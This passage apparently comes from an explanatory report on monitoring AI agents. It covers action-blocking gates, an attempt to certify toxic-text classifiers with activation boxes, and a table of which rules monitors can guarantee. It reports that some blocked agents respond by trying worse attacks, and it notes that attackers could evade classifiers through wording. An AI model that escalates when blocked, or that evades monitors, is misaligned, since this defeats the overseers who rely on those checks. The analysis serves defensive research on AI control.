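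Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a repeat of 389 runs, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray proves that tests without a gate can't in general predict how an agent will respond to being blocked, because two agents may behave identically until then, when one stops and the other tries something worse. A low error rate on a fixed list of actions is therefore not enough, and developers have to test a gate with the agent running.

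### An attempt to certify classifiers

Testing can find attacks that work, but it can't show that no others exist. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that classifiers catch every example in a region of harmful content. They trained three toxic-text classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Like Anthropic's probe, each classifier ends with a weighted sum of internal numbers, which it converts into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues recorded these numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The lowest score in the box occurs where each number with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each number with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

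Suppose a text is represented by two numbers, x and y, and its total is 2x − y − 1. Two toxic texts are at (1, 0) and (3, 2). Their totals are 1 and 3, which convert to scores of 0.73 and 0.95, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags both. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in x and from 0 to 2 in y. The lowest total in the box is −1, at (1, 2), which converts to a score of 0.27. The box fails because this score is below the threshold, although no known text is at that point and perhaps no text could be.

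All three classifiers failed this test, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box or several smaller ones. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already scored far below the threshold, so any box containing one of them had to fail. The result confirms that the classifiers miss some toxic texts but reveals little about how many. It also doesn't produce new attacks, because there is no way to turn a point in the box back into a sentence.

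Kezins and colleagues therefore fitted smooth probability distributions to the same numbers and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, it rose to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. But the classifiers' accuracy on 100 harmless texts implies that, at those thresholds, BERT wrongly flagged 59 and GPT-2 wrongly flagged 83. Llama wrongly flagged 3 and caught all 100 toxic texts in the same test, so its lower coverage is weak evidence that it was a worse classifier.

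Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the classifier's last step, so an attacker could look for toxic wording that the earlier steps place outside the box. The proof is exact, but the box is only a guess at where harmful content lies. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of toxic texts that hadn't been used to draw it.

### Guarantees for actions and for judgments of harm

Guarantees are strongest for rules about actions that a monitor can identify from reliable records. They weaken the more a rule depends on meaning, on what would have happened otherwise, or on consequences outside the computer.

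| Rule | What the monitor has to know | Available guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No direct connection to an address off the list | The destination | The monitor can block every such connection |
| At most $100 a day to any recipient | Amounts, recipients and the date | The monitor can block every payment over the limit |
| No personal information to unapproved recipients | What the text means | An error rate, if future cases resemble the test cases |
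| No leak of a secret by any route | Every channel, and what the program would have done with another secret | Stricter rules, or limits on how fast known channels can leak |
| Nothing harmful | Purposes, permissions and consequences | None in general |

The guarantees in the first two rows hold only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the agent cannot alter the monitor or its records, and the monitor's code correctly applies the rules. The flaws in coding agents' sandboxes were mostly failures of these conditions.

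A developer who needs a guarantee can sometimes replace a broad rule with a narrower one. For example, a company could let its agent email only approved recipients instead of judging whether each email contains personal information. A monitor can fully enforce the narrower rule, but the agent can no longer answer a new customer, and an approved recipient may still get information they shouldn't. CaMeL makes a similar trade-off when it blocks data from an untrusted source without deciding whether the data is malicious.

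For work that needs open-ended access, there may be no narrow rule that is both safe enough and permissive enough. In security testing, a monitor can check each target against a list of permitted targets, but someone still has to confirm that the owners agreed to the testing.
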